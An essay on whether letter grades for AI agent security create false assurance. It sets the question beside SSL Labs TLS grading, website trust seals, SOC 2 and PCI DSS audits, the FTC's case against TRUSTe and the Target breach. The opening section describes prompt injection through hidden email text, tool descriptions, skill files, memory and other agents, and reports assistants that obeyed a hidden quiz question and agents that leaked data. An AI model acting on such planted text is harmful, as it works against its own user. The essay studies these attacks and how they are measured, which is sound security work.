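# Letter grades for AI agent security and the false assurance they can create

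## What a security grade for an AI agent claims

A security grade for an AI agent is a letter, or sometimes a number out of 100, that sums up how the agent behaved when testers attacked it. Several organisations now publish such grades for agents and for the programs that supply agents with tools. The grade usually comes from a longer assessment, which few people read. Most people know the assessment by its letter or number, which is called the headline grade.

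An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses much the same wording. An agent works in a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool carries it out and returns a result, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Whatever the tool returns therefore becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

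### Why an agent can mistake text for orders

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarize the morning's mail. One message is a newsletter whose publisher has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to list the newsletter first and call it important. The user never sees the line, but the assistant reads it. If the summary opens with the newsletter as a result, the publisher has changed the assistant's work without any access to the assistant or its user.

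This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. (Security writers often call this indirect prompt injection, and call it direct when the user types the hostile text.) The newsletter does little damage, but if an agent can also send mail, the same kind of attack might get it to forward private messages to a stranger.

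Current assistants still act on text that their users cannot see. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five questions visible on the page and a sixth present only in the file's text. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

A person reading the mailbox would know that the user's request is an instruction and the newsletter is not, but a language model has no built-in division between the two. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of every email as one long string, which it continues one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares attacks that exploit this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types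 a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with queries that keep the visitor's text in a slot the database never executes, but language models have no equivalent slot.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train models to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by these tags. They put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Then they wrapped an entire short conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, in user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the reasoning passages still registered as reasoning with an average probability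 of 85%, the same as under the correct tags, so their style had outweighed the tags. The classifier was also a good predictor of which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where the planted text registered least strongly as coming from a trusted source, and 70% where it registered most strongly.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models that represent instructions and data in the same space cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something outside that space keeps the two apart. An agent could still resist nearly every attack, so the useful question is how well it resists them. There is too little record of past harm to judge this yet. The security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 risk list, for the third year running, but few incidents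 are on record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A buyer comparing two agents therefore has to rely mostly on tests.

### Where hostile text gets in

A channel, which some papers call a "surface", is the place where hostile text enters an agent. Web pages, emails and files are the familiar channels. They usually reach the model as tool output, which is whatever a tool returns to the agent. Tool output also includes things few people think of as documents, such as a calendar entry or a database row. Agents that operate a screen take in screenshots. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that attackers can put instructions into images, video and audio as well as text.

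Malicious text can also reach an agent through its tool descriptions, skill files and memory, and through messages from other agents. A tool description tells an agent what a tool does, and the agent reads it before using the tool. Many descriptions come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A skill file holds written instructions for a type of job. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent typically loads the name and one-line description of every skill when it starts, and may load the full instructions when a description matches the task. Agents also keep memory. The personal agents that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) covers store it in text files, with lasting lessons separate from daily notes, so a planted sentence can outlive the session in which it arrived. Agents also read messages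 from other agents, which an attacker may already have compromised. OWASP includes this danger in its separate list of agent risks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

A coarse count therefore gives nine channels. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 36 places to plant text across three test environments, and shows that agents obeyed the same text more often in some places than in others. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) observes that most benchmarks still attack through a single channel and report the result as a property of the model.

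### From a list of attacks to a letter

A grader first has to choose attacks. The easiest choice is a fixed attack suite, a list of attacks written in advance and run unchanged against every agent. Repeating the test takes little effort. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment with 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker's goals, paired within each of four settings to make 629 test cases.

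A fixed test suite leaves out every channel and wording that is not on its list. David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. The suite also leaves out adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the system behaves. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add such attacks, but graders don't have to. Listed items can also be poor. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues checked ten requests that a chatbot test had treated as breaches of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless.

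Next the grader runs the attacks, often once each. Models vary from run to run, and an attacker who fails can often try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts and a 98% chance in 392, the number of tries behind one published success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured the effect of repeated attempts on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that newer ones have long replaced. The average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. A grade based on single attempts doesn't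 account for an attacker who keeps trying. It also applies only to the version of the model and the set of safeguards tested, such as filters and permission checks.

A person or program then judges each run, reducing a whole sequence of actions to a yes or a no. AgentDojo uses a program that inspects the final state of the mailbox or bank account. One of its attacks tries to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, and every such run counted as a failed attack. A "no" also doesn't show why the attack failed. The agent may have recognised the attack and refused, or it may have passed over the planted text. Weak models sometimes accept the attacker's goal but fail to carry it out, so their incompetence can be mistaken for security.

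Some graders use a second language model as the judge, which saves writing a check for every goal, but planted text that fools the agent may fool the judge as well. Ordinary errors matter even without that. Suppose the true success rate is *α*, and the judge correctly flags a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. The expected result is then

measured rate = *t* · *α* + *f* · (1 − *α*)

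Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

After judging the runs, the grader can compute the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate doesn't show how many attacks were run. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the rate is 0%, but an agent with a true rate of nearly 6% would produce that result one time in twenty. If none of 5,000 attacks succeeds, the rate is also 0%, but the evidence is far stronger. The rate also means little unless it is reported with the channel, the attacker and the number of attempts.

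Weighting and averaging the rates removes most of the remaining detail. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which tested models of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generation, reported an overall rate of 31.9% for three families of attack whose individual rates ranged from 22.6% to 38.7%. CAISI's average of 57% counted sending a harmless email to a stranger the same as running a malicious program on the user's computer. It also hid how much the success rates of the five goals differed. If each goal had succeeded 57% of the time, 25 independent attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%. It rose only to 80%, so at least one goal must have been much harder to reach than the rest.

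The choice of weights alone can change the grade. Suppose 2% of attacks on an agent succeed through each of four channels, and 60% succeed through tool descriptions. If all five channels count equally, the average is 13.6% and the score out of 100 is 86.4. If tool descriptions carry only 5% of the weight, the average falls to 4.9% and the score rises to 95.1. If an A starts at 90, the same runs earn a B with equal weights and an A with the second set. The worst-channel rate, which is the highest attack success rate among the channels tested, is 60% in both cases.

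The last step is to apply the cut-offs, which hide how far apart the scores are. Agents scoring 90.1 and 99.9 both get an A. An agent scoring 89.9 gets a lower grade than one scoring 90.1, even though a second run of the tests might reverse their order. Readers cannot recover the underlying rates from the letter. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) therefore makes whoever reports a result responsible for keeping the detail that later conclusions will need.

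### Three readings of an "A"

Someone who sees an A beside an agent's name may take it to mean that the agent resisted the attacks it was tested on, that it resists similar attacks in general, or that it is safe to deploy.

Chouldechova and colleagues call such claims descriptive, inferential and evaluative, and explain the difference with an imaginary drug trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the old one. This is a descriptive claim about the patients in the trial. The claim that other patients would do better on the new treatment is inferential, and depends on how well the trial's patients represent them. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, and may also depend on side effects and cost.

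For an agent, the first claim concerns recorded test results, and it holds if the testers ran and judged the attacks properly. The second requires the suite to represent the attacks the agent will meet. This is harder to achieve than in medicine, because attackers look for whatever the suite missed. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that applies here. We would expect a clean result from an agent that resists prompt injection in general, but also from one that resists only commands in emails, or one that has learned only the phrasings in the suite. All three descriptions fit every test case but imply different results for the next attack. Adding more cases of the same sort will not show which description is correct, though testing a new channel or using an adaptive attacker might.

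Whether an agent is safe to deploy depends on facts outside the test. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection with limited impact on a tightly confined agent could lead to stolen data if the agent had broad access to files and stored passwords. A C-graded agent that can only read public web pages may be safer to deploy than an A-graded agent that can move money.

False assurance is confidence in a system's security that goes beyond what its tests support. Here, it means moving from the first claim to the second or third without further evidence. This can happen even when every number in the assessment is correct. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains how, using the view from educational testing that a score is valid or invalid only as support for a particular conclusion. Repeating the test does not help much because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can return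 the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is supposed to measure.

Reynolds describes how vendors advertised AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. No one had shown that the design would prevent hallucinations. With agents, different people often hold the information needed to fill such gaps. The grader knows which attacks the agent faced, and the company that installs it knows what the agent can read, send and delete.

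## SSL Labs: grading encrypted connections

Websites had letter grades for security long before AI agents did. The best-known scheme, SSL Labs, grades a web server's Transport Layer Security (TLS) configuration. TLS encrypts the connection between two computers, such as a browser and a web server, so that outsiders cannot read the data in transit. It also protects the data's integrity, so nobody can alter it unnoticed, according to *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Security guidelines version 2025-05* (2025) from NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cyber security centre.

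TLS has several versions and works with many encryption methods, some of which attackers can break. An administrator who leaves an old version or method switched on may never notice, because the site still works normally. In July 2009 the security engineer Ivan Ristic published a rating guide and a free online test so that administrators could check a server without first becoming experts (Ristic, 2009, *Announcing the SSL Server Rating Guide and the Public SSL Server Database*). The security company Qualys now runs the test, which still uses the protocol's older name, SSL. Anyone can enter a site's address and get a letter grade in a minute or two.

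### How SSL Labs calculates a grade

The test starts with the site's certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The file carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a site. F5's *Security Sidebar*, a networking company's guide for administrators who want a better grade, lists the faults that bring the score to zero, including a certificate that has expired or been revoked, one that belongs to a different site, and one that no trusted authority has signed. SSL Labs (2014) later introduced letters for two of these problems, T for a certificate that browsers do not trust and M for a name that does not match.

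The server then gets three scores out of 100.

| Category | Weight | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol support | 30% | TLS 1.2 and 1.3: 100; TLS 1.1: 95; TLS 1.0: 90; SSL 3.0: 80; SSL 2.0: 0 |
| Key exchange | 30% | 4,096-bit key: 100; 2,048-bit: 90; 1,024-bit: 80; 512-bit: 40 |
| Cipher strength | 40% | 256 bits or more: 100; 128 to 255 bits: 80; under 128 bits: 20; no encryption: 0 |

Key exchange is the step in which the browser and the server agree on a secret key. Ciphers are the algorithms that then encrypt the data. Most servers accept several protocol versions and several ciphers, and in these two categories SSL Labs averages the best and the worst option and ignores anything in between. The total is

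total = 0.3 · protocol + 0.3 · key exchange + 0.4 · cipher

but a zero in any one category makes the total zero. A total of at least 80 is an A, 65 a B, 50 a C, 35 a D and 20 an E. Anything lower is an F.

That grade is provisional. A second set of rules determines the final grade in most cases, according to an explanation that mslogic.gr, a small web agency, gives its clients. Some rules set a ceiling, so a server that still accepts TLS 1.0 or 1.1 cannot get more than a B, however high its total. Others give an automatic F, for example to a server with any of certain known flaws. A server with good settings but a warning gets an A-. An A+ requires no warnings and HSTS set for at least six months. HSTS is a setting that makes browsers use only encrypted connections to the site.

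The rules exist partly because the formula can give a high grade to a server that accepts weak encryption. For example, a server might have TLS 1.2, a 2,048-bit key and ciphers ranging from 256 bits down to 56, which is short enough for an attacker to try every key. Its cipher score is (100 + 20) / 2 = 60, and its total is 30 + 27 + 24 = 81, an A. Ristic (2016) admitted that the cipher formula was "not producing desired results" and announced explicit penalties for weak ciphers.

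By then, Qualys had removed the number from the site's results so that people would concentrate on the letter (*SSL Labs Update Increases Security Requirements*, 2013). Ristic (2017), in *SSL Labs Grading Redesign (Preview 1)*, called a new grading method long overdue, but Qualys went on patching the old one. The guide is now at version 2009r, dated 16 May 2025, according to *Merge pull request #2830 from magnuslarsen/3.1dev*, an update to testssl.sh, a scanner that copies the rules. Qualys keeps the year in the version number to show that the guide is still conceptually the one from 2009.

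### One server, step by step

In September 2025, SSL Labs gave morstonhall.com's server an A+. Qualys' *SSL Report* (2025) lists the server's settings, so anyone can recalculate the grade.

1. The certificate matches the site's name, has not expired and comes from an authority that the major browsers trust.
2. The server accepts only TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3, so its protocol score is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100.
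3. Its key has 2,048 bits, for a key exchange score of 90.
4. Its ciphers range from 128 to 256 bits, for a cipher score of (80 + 100) / 2 = 90.
5. The total is 0.3 · 100 + 0.3 · 90 + 0.4 · 90 = 93, an A.
6. No ceiling applies, the tests for known flaws all came back negative, and the server has a year of HSTS. The A becomes an A+.

The report also shows that SSL Labs gave an A+ without completing one check. It tried to read the issuer's list of revoked certificates but got an error, so it could not tell whether this certificate was on the list.

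The rules can lower this server's grade even when its total barely changes. Without TLS 1.3, its total would still be 93, but it would get an A- under a change announced in February 2025 (Qualys, 2025). If TLS 1.0 were also enabled, the total would fall only to 91.5, but the grade would drop to a B.

Certificate View, a Qualys tool for companies that manage many certificates, would probably give the morstonhall.com server an F as it stands. Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process* says that Certificate View fails any server that uses CBC ciphers with TLS 1.2 or earlier, because of an attack known as GOLDENDOODLE. The morstonhall.com server offers two such ciphers. SSL Labs labels both of them weak, but it also tested the server for GOLDENDOODLE and found that the attack would not work. Certificate View bases its F on the ciphers alone, which is enough to turn an A+ into an F. It is more lenient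 than SSL Labs about revoked certificates, deducting nothing where SSL Labs gives an F.

### Grades that fall while the server stays the same

SSL Labs announced on 21 January 2014 that a server without TLS 1.2 could no longer get more than a B (Ristic, 2014). Only about 20% of servers supported TLS 1.2 at the time. In May 2015, SSL Labs lowered the maximum to a C, and many administrators asked for an explanation (Ristic, 2015). A server whose configuration had not changed could therefore go from an A to a C in sixteen months.

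A server's grade could fall to a C because SSL Labs had raised its standard, even if the server hadn't changed. Raising the standard is reasonable, since old encryption methods become easier to break. But someone who sees only the C can't tell whether the administrator made the configuration worse or left it alone. An A is also hard to interpret without a date, since a server that earned one in 2013 might not earn one today with the same configuration.

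Qualys has softened some of these changes by announcing them in advance. *SSL Labs Grade Change for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 Protocols* (2018) appeared more than a year before the B ceiling for those versions took effect on 31 January 2020, and the test displayed warnings in the final months before the change.

Grades can change even when the standard doesn't. Ristic (2016) warned in *SSL Labs* that a better way of detecting obsolete ciphers would lower a few sites' grades under the existing rules. Other changes favour servers. In 2025, Qualys stopped marking servers down for lacking a defence against forced downgrades to older protocol versions, because TLS 1.3 had made that defence unnecessary.

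Other TLS tests are also becoming stricter in 2026. Internet.nl (2026), a Dutch testing service, told users in April that servers that had passed its old test might show problems in the new one. How's My SSL?, which tests the browser's side of the connection, lowered its rating of TLS 1.2 from acceptable to "Improvable" in June and will lower it to "Bad" on 14 December (*TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes*, 2026).

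### Heartbleed: a flaw outside the test

OpenSSL is free software that many web servers use for TLS. On 14 March 2012 its developers released version 1.0.1, which contained a mistake in a little-used feature called heartbeat. The mistake, later named Heartbleed, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and the private key that proves the server's identity. The OpenSSL project disclosed it on 7 April 2014.

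SSL Labs released a new version of its test the day after Heartbleed was disclosed (Ristic, 2014, *SSL Labs Test for the Heartbleed Attack*). Qualys (2014) reported that traffic to the site had already grown by an order of magnitude. SSL Labs also added Heartbleed to the list of flaws that result in an automatic F.

But for the two years before that, the flaw didn't affect anyone's grade. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, used scans of the web's top million sites to estimate that between 24% and 55% of popular sites with encrypted connections had the flaw. At least 44 of the top 100 sites had it.

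The January 2014 revision made matters slightly worse by requiring TLS 1.2 for an A. OpenSSL first supported TLS 1.2 in version 1.0.1, the same release that introduced Heartbleed. For eleven weeks, a site that ran OpenSSL could get an A only by using a version with the flaw, unless its administrators had rebuilt the software without heartbeat or had early warning and patched it. A site on an older version was safe from Heartbleed but could get no better than a B, so an administrator who upgraded OpenSSL to improve the grade also made the site vulnerable. Ristic had good reasons to require TLS 1.2 and no way of knowing about the flaw.

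The test also could not detect whether someone had copied a server's private key before the server was patched. Patching stops new leaks but does not protect a key that has already been copied, so Ristic told administrators to replace the key and certificate and revoke the old certificate as well. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. A commenter under Ristic's post described a system administrator who refused to revoke old certificates because the test would show an A+ without it. This is only one person's account, but it is a clear case of false assurance, because the administrator took a grade for the server's current settings as evidence that nobody had stolen the key earlier.

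Even a negative result for the flaw itself could be wrong. Ristic advised anyone running an affected version to assume the worst whatever the test showed. The academic team's own scanner recorded a server as safe whenever a check timed out, and the team estimated the resulting rate of missed vulnerabilities at between 6.5% and 10.5%.

### Signal's "T"

A bad grade can also mislead. People who read the code of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, sometimes test its server addresses on SSL Labs, get a T, and send the company a screenshot because they are worried. *Certifiably "F"ine* (jlund, 2020), a post on Signal's blog, explains why they needn't be.

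A browser has to connect to sites that its makers have never heard of, so it comes with a list of certificate authorities to trust. Firefox has more than 175 root certificates on its list. An attacker who gained control of any of them could issue a certificate for almost any site, and the browser would accept it. The Signal app connects only to Signal's own servers, so its developers created their own root certificate and built it into the app, which rejects certificates from anyone else. Browsers don't have that root on their lists, so SSL Labs gives Signal's servers a T.

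The T is correct for browsers but is a false alarm for people who use the app, which doesn't connect through a browser. Signal could get an A by using a certificate from one of the usual authorities, but it would then have to trust an outside organisation, which it doesn't currently need to do. By jlund's argument, the better grade would come with weaker security. The logic seems right to me for any app whose developer controls both ends of the connection.

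### Did the grades improve servers?

Administrators care about their letter grades. F5 wrote its guide to help them raise those grades, and one reader posted a configuration that had earned an A+. Ristic hoped that grading would improve server security, but it is harder to establish whether it did.

Website encryption has at least improved. The 20% figure for TLS 1.2 in January 2014 came from SSL Pulse, Qualys's regular survey of popular websites. By June 2025, support had reached 100% for TLS 1.2 and 75.3% for TLS 1.3, according to SSL Insights' *SSL / TLS Security*. SSL Insights' *30+ Latest SSL/TLS Certificates Statistics 2026* reports that the same survey still rated the security of 28.7% of 134,380 sites as inadequate. Counts of a particular feature are more useful here than counts of A grades, because the grading rules have changed so often that a change in the share of A grades could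 reflect the rules as much as the servers.

Administrators also had other reasons to drop old versions of TLS. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop supporting TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Qualys announced its B ceiling for those versions five weeks later. An administrator who turned them off in 2020 may have wanted a better grade, or may have noticed that browsers were about to stop using them. Many others will have made no decision, because newer server software came with newer versions of TLS. The 2014 revision is more likely to have had a real effect, since SSL Labs was then asking for something that four in five servers lacked. But there was no comparison group of administrators who never saw a grade.

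Durumeric and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, though on warnings instead of grades. Three weeks after the disclosure of Heartbleed, they began contacting the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They sent the warnings in two waves so they could compare operators who had been warned with those who had not yet been. The warning raised the rate of patching by 47%. So warning administrators about a problem can get them to fix it, at least when the problem is urgent and the message reaches them directly. People usually see an SSL Labs grade only if they look for it, and a B for an old protocol version is much less alarming than Heartbleed. To measure the effect of grades, someone would have to send them to randomly chosen administrators and see whether their servers improved more than the rest.

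### Why encrypted connections suit a grade

Before an encrypted connection can start, the browser and the server must agree on a protocol version and a cipher. A tester can therefore find out what a server accepts by requesting it, as a browser would. SSL Labs proposes ciphers one at a time and records which ones the server accepts. It also imitates the opening exchange of more than 60 browsers and other programs to see which options each would get. The test of morstonhall.com took 75 seconds.

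The encryption options a server can offer come from a finite, public list, and cryptographers have studied their weaknesses for years. Once they publish a new flaw, a tester can usually write one check for it and run it on every server. Attackers can't make a server accept a disabled cipher by rewording the request. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the step from a descriptive claim to an inferential one is short here, because SSL Labs reads the same settings that will apply to the next visitor's browser. The step is much longer for an AI agent, because the next attacker can reword the attack.

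Even for TLS, Qualys acknowledges that a remote test can't detect everything that affects forward secrecy, which keeps old conversations safe if someone later steals the server's key. Forward secrecy depends partly on how long the server stores certain session data and whether it reuses keys. The grade also covers only the connection, so a shop with an A+ may still keep its customers' passwords in a file that anyone can download.

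## Trust seals and compliance certificates

Anyone can repeat an SSL Labs test in a minute or two. Most facts about a company's security are harder to check from outside. A customer can't see whether an online shop deletes old records, or whether it closes an employee's account on the day they leave. So companies pay an assessor to check these things, then show customers the result as a badge or certificate.

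A badge means that an assessor examined a certain part of the business, called the scope, and found certain controls there at a certain time. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a second login step. Few badges show the list of controls, the scope or the date.

### What the common badges cover

| Badge | Who checks | What they check | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website security seal | The seal company's scanner | A website's pages, for known kinds of flaw | The latest scan, usually daily or weekly |
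| PCI DSS assessment | An approved assessor, or the business itself if it is small | Systems that handle payment cards | The time of the assessment, repeated yearly |
| SOC 2 Type I report | An accounting firm | Whether the company's controls are suitably designed | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm | Whether the controls also worked in practice | A period, often three to twelve months |

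The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of rules that card companies impose on businesses that take cards. It mainly covers the technologies that "store, process, or transmit" card data, in the words of a settlement with the retailer Target published by the State of Connecticut. A business can narrow the assessment by separating those systems from the rest of its network, which makes the assessment cheaper but leaves more of the business unexamined.

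SOC 2 is a type of report that accountants write about a company that handles other companies' data. Suppose the company says it closes the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks whether the company has a suitable procedure for this. For a Type II report, the auditor also picks some people who left during the period and checks when their accounts were closed. A Type II report can list failures, but a buyer who sees only a SOC 2 logo may not learn about them.

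### Why a dishonest site might want a seal more

Privacy seals spread across the web in the late 1990s. The best known came from TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on their own accounts of how they handled personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

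If a trust seal is easy to get, a dishonest site can have more reason to pay for one than a famous shop does. The shop gains little because its customers already trust it, but a site that plans to spam its users may gain a lot. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are often the keenest to buy. A strict check reduces the problem because the dishonest site would have to change its business to pass.

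A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

To test this, Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

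Among roughly half a million of the most visited sites, most of those with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy by this measure, but 50 of the 924 (5.4%) were not, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, at about 0.38% against 0.17%.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. Its objection that the two used different standards was reasonable, since TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how much email a site could send. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors don't study the rules and take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. If he is right, his study is better evidence of what people wrongly infer from the seal than of whether TRUSTe applied its own rules.

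Another possible explanation is that TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse, though by a smaller margin.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine had stricter requirements, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites. That difference could be chance, and it disappeared when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads. The stricter process was also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued just 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

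TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse over time. None of its 28 certified sites from January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 from January 2006. The 2006 group included less visited sites, which may be why its figure is below 5.4%. Edelman had no record of how the early members behaved in 1998, so he assumed that their behavior had not changed since.

Edelman suggests that some visitors are slow to learn to ignore a seal like this, and continue to trust it because its first holders deserved it. TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since the sites it judged were paying it. By one count that Edelman cites, it had revoked two certificates in ten years.

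### Security seals and what their scanners missed

TRUSTe's seal was about privacy. Other companies sell seals that mark a site as free of security flaws. They check the site with an automated scanner that tries a list of known attacks, much like the fixed attack suites now used on AI agents. *Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 study by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten of these companies and found 8,302 sites that used their seals.

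The researchers first compared 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed sites of the same type and similar popularity, checking each for nine signs of good or bad security practice that a visitor's browser can detect. Six showed no significant difference. Sealed sites did better on one, a setting that makes it harder to steal login cookies, and worse on the other two. None of these signs proves that a site is secure or insecure, but the results don't suggest that seal buyers took more care.

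The team then asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. The researchers spent one working day on each site and found severe flaws in seven. In three of the four shops, they could order goods at prices they chose. A scanner is unlikely to catch that kind of flaw, because finding it requires an understanding of how prices should work. But six of the nine sites also had simple flaws that a scanner should have found. This part of the study shows that one person can break into a sealed site in a day. It can't show that sealed sites are worse than others, because nine volunteers are a small, unusual sample and the team attacked no unsealed sites for comparison.

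In the most direct test, the researchers built a shop with twelve known flaws and bought seals or got free trials from eight of the companies. The best scanner found five of the eleven flaws it was meant to look for, and two found none. Three ordinary commercial scanners found five or six, so the problem was partly automated scanning in general. Seal companies may also set their scanners to report less, since a false alarm would remove the badge a customer is paying for.

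The scanners were also easy to evade. The researchers could recognise a scanner's visit and show it a harmless page instead of the shop, which hid every flaw from all eight scanners. Some site owners apparently do something similar. A commenter on an article by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, said they handled card compliance for a small online retailer by switching off the offending services for ten minutes during each quarterly scan.

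Seals can also help attackers. When a scanner finds a flaw and the owner doesn't fix it in time, most seal companies hide the seal. Ordinary visitors don't notice, but an attacker who checks every day can notice when a seal vanishes and infer that the site probably has a flaw. Van Goethem and colleagues checked their 8,302 sites daily for two months. The seal disappeared or reappeared on 333 of them and was hidden throughout on another 189, though some owners in the second group may simply have stopped paying.

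Seal companies have no good option when a scanner finds a flaw in a site, because leaving the seal up gives visitors false assurance and removing it shows attackers where to look. The researchers point out that a grace period before removal helps only if the site's owner uses it to fix the flaw. A public grade for an AI agent would have the same problem if it dropped as soon as testers found a new attack.

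### TRUSTe and the missing reviews

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every company each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a case against it. The FTC's *Complaint* (2015), formally issued the following March, alleged that TRUSTe had not done the annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. A visitor who clicked on a seal reached a page on TRUSTe's site that confirmed the seal and gave its validity date, even if TRUSTe had not reviewed the company that year.

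The FTC also objected to how some certified sites described TRUSTe. TRUSTe had been a non-profit until July 2008 and had given clients a sentence saying so for their privacy policies. After it became a for-profit company, it kept recertifying policies that still contained the sentence, some until 2013.

TRUSTe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), its chief executive said the missed reviews involved customers on multiyear contracts, "the vast majority" of whom had a review every other year. That would mean most of these seals rested on a check up to two years old. The FTC did not allege that these companies had broken TRUSTe's privacy rules between reviews. Many may well have followed the rules throughout, but TRUSTe had not checked in the years it skipped.

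The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015) required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The order also bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how or how often it reviews companies. For its children's privacy programme, TRUSTe had to explain its checks to the FTC in a sworn statement every year for ten years.

### Target, 53 days after its certificate

Target's chief financial officer told the US Senate that the security company Trustwave had certified the retailer as compliant with PCI DSS on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). Intruders entered Target's network less than two months later, on 12 November. They put malicious software on its cash registers and stole the details of about 40 million payment cards, along with personal data on up to 70 million customers.

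The attackers got in with a login stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, which used Target's network for billing and project management. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on published accounts, notes that PCI DSS required a second login step for remote access to payment networks. The contractor's billing system wasn't part of the payment network, and Target rarely asked small contractors for a second step. The attackers could start outside the card systems and work their way in. Target's staff didn't act on the alarms its security software raised while the attackers were installing their tools.

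Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its network, and KrebsOnSecurity later obtained the confidential report. Once inside the network, Verizon's testers found nothing that limited their access to the cash registers, and in one case they reached the checkouts through a deli meat scale in a different store. They also found default passwords and missing security updates, and within a week they had cracked 86% of the passwords they collected. In February 2014 Verizon attacked from the internet and couldn't take control of any system it tested. Target had begun making repairs by then, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a buyer who saw only the February result would have known little about what an attacker could reach with a contractor's login.

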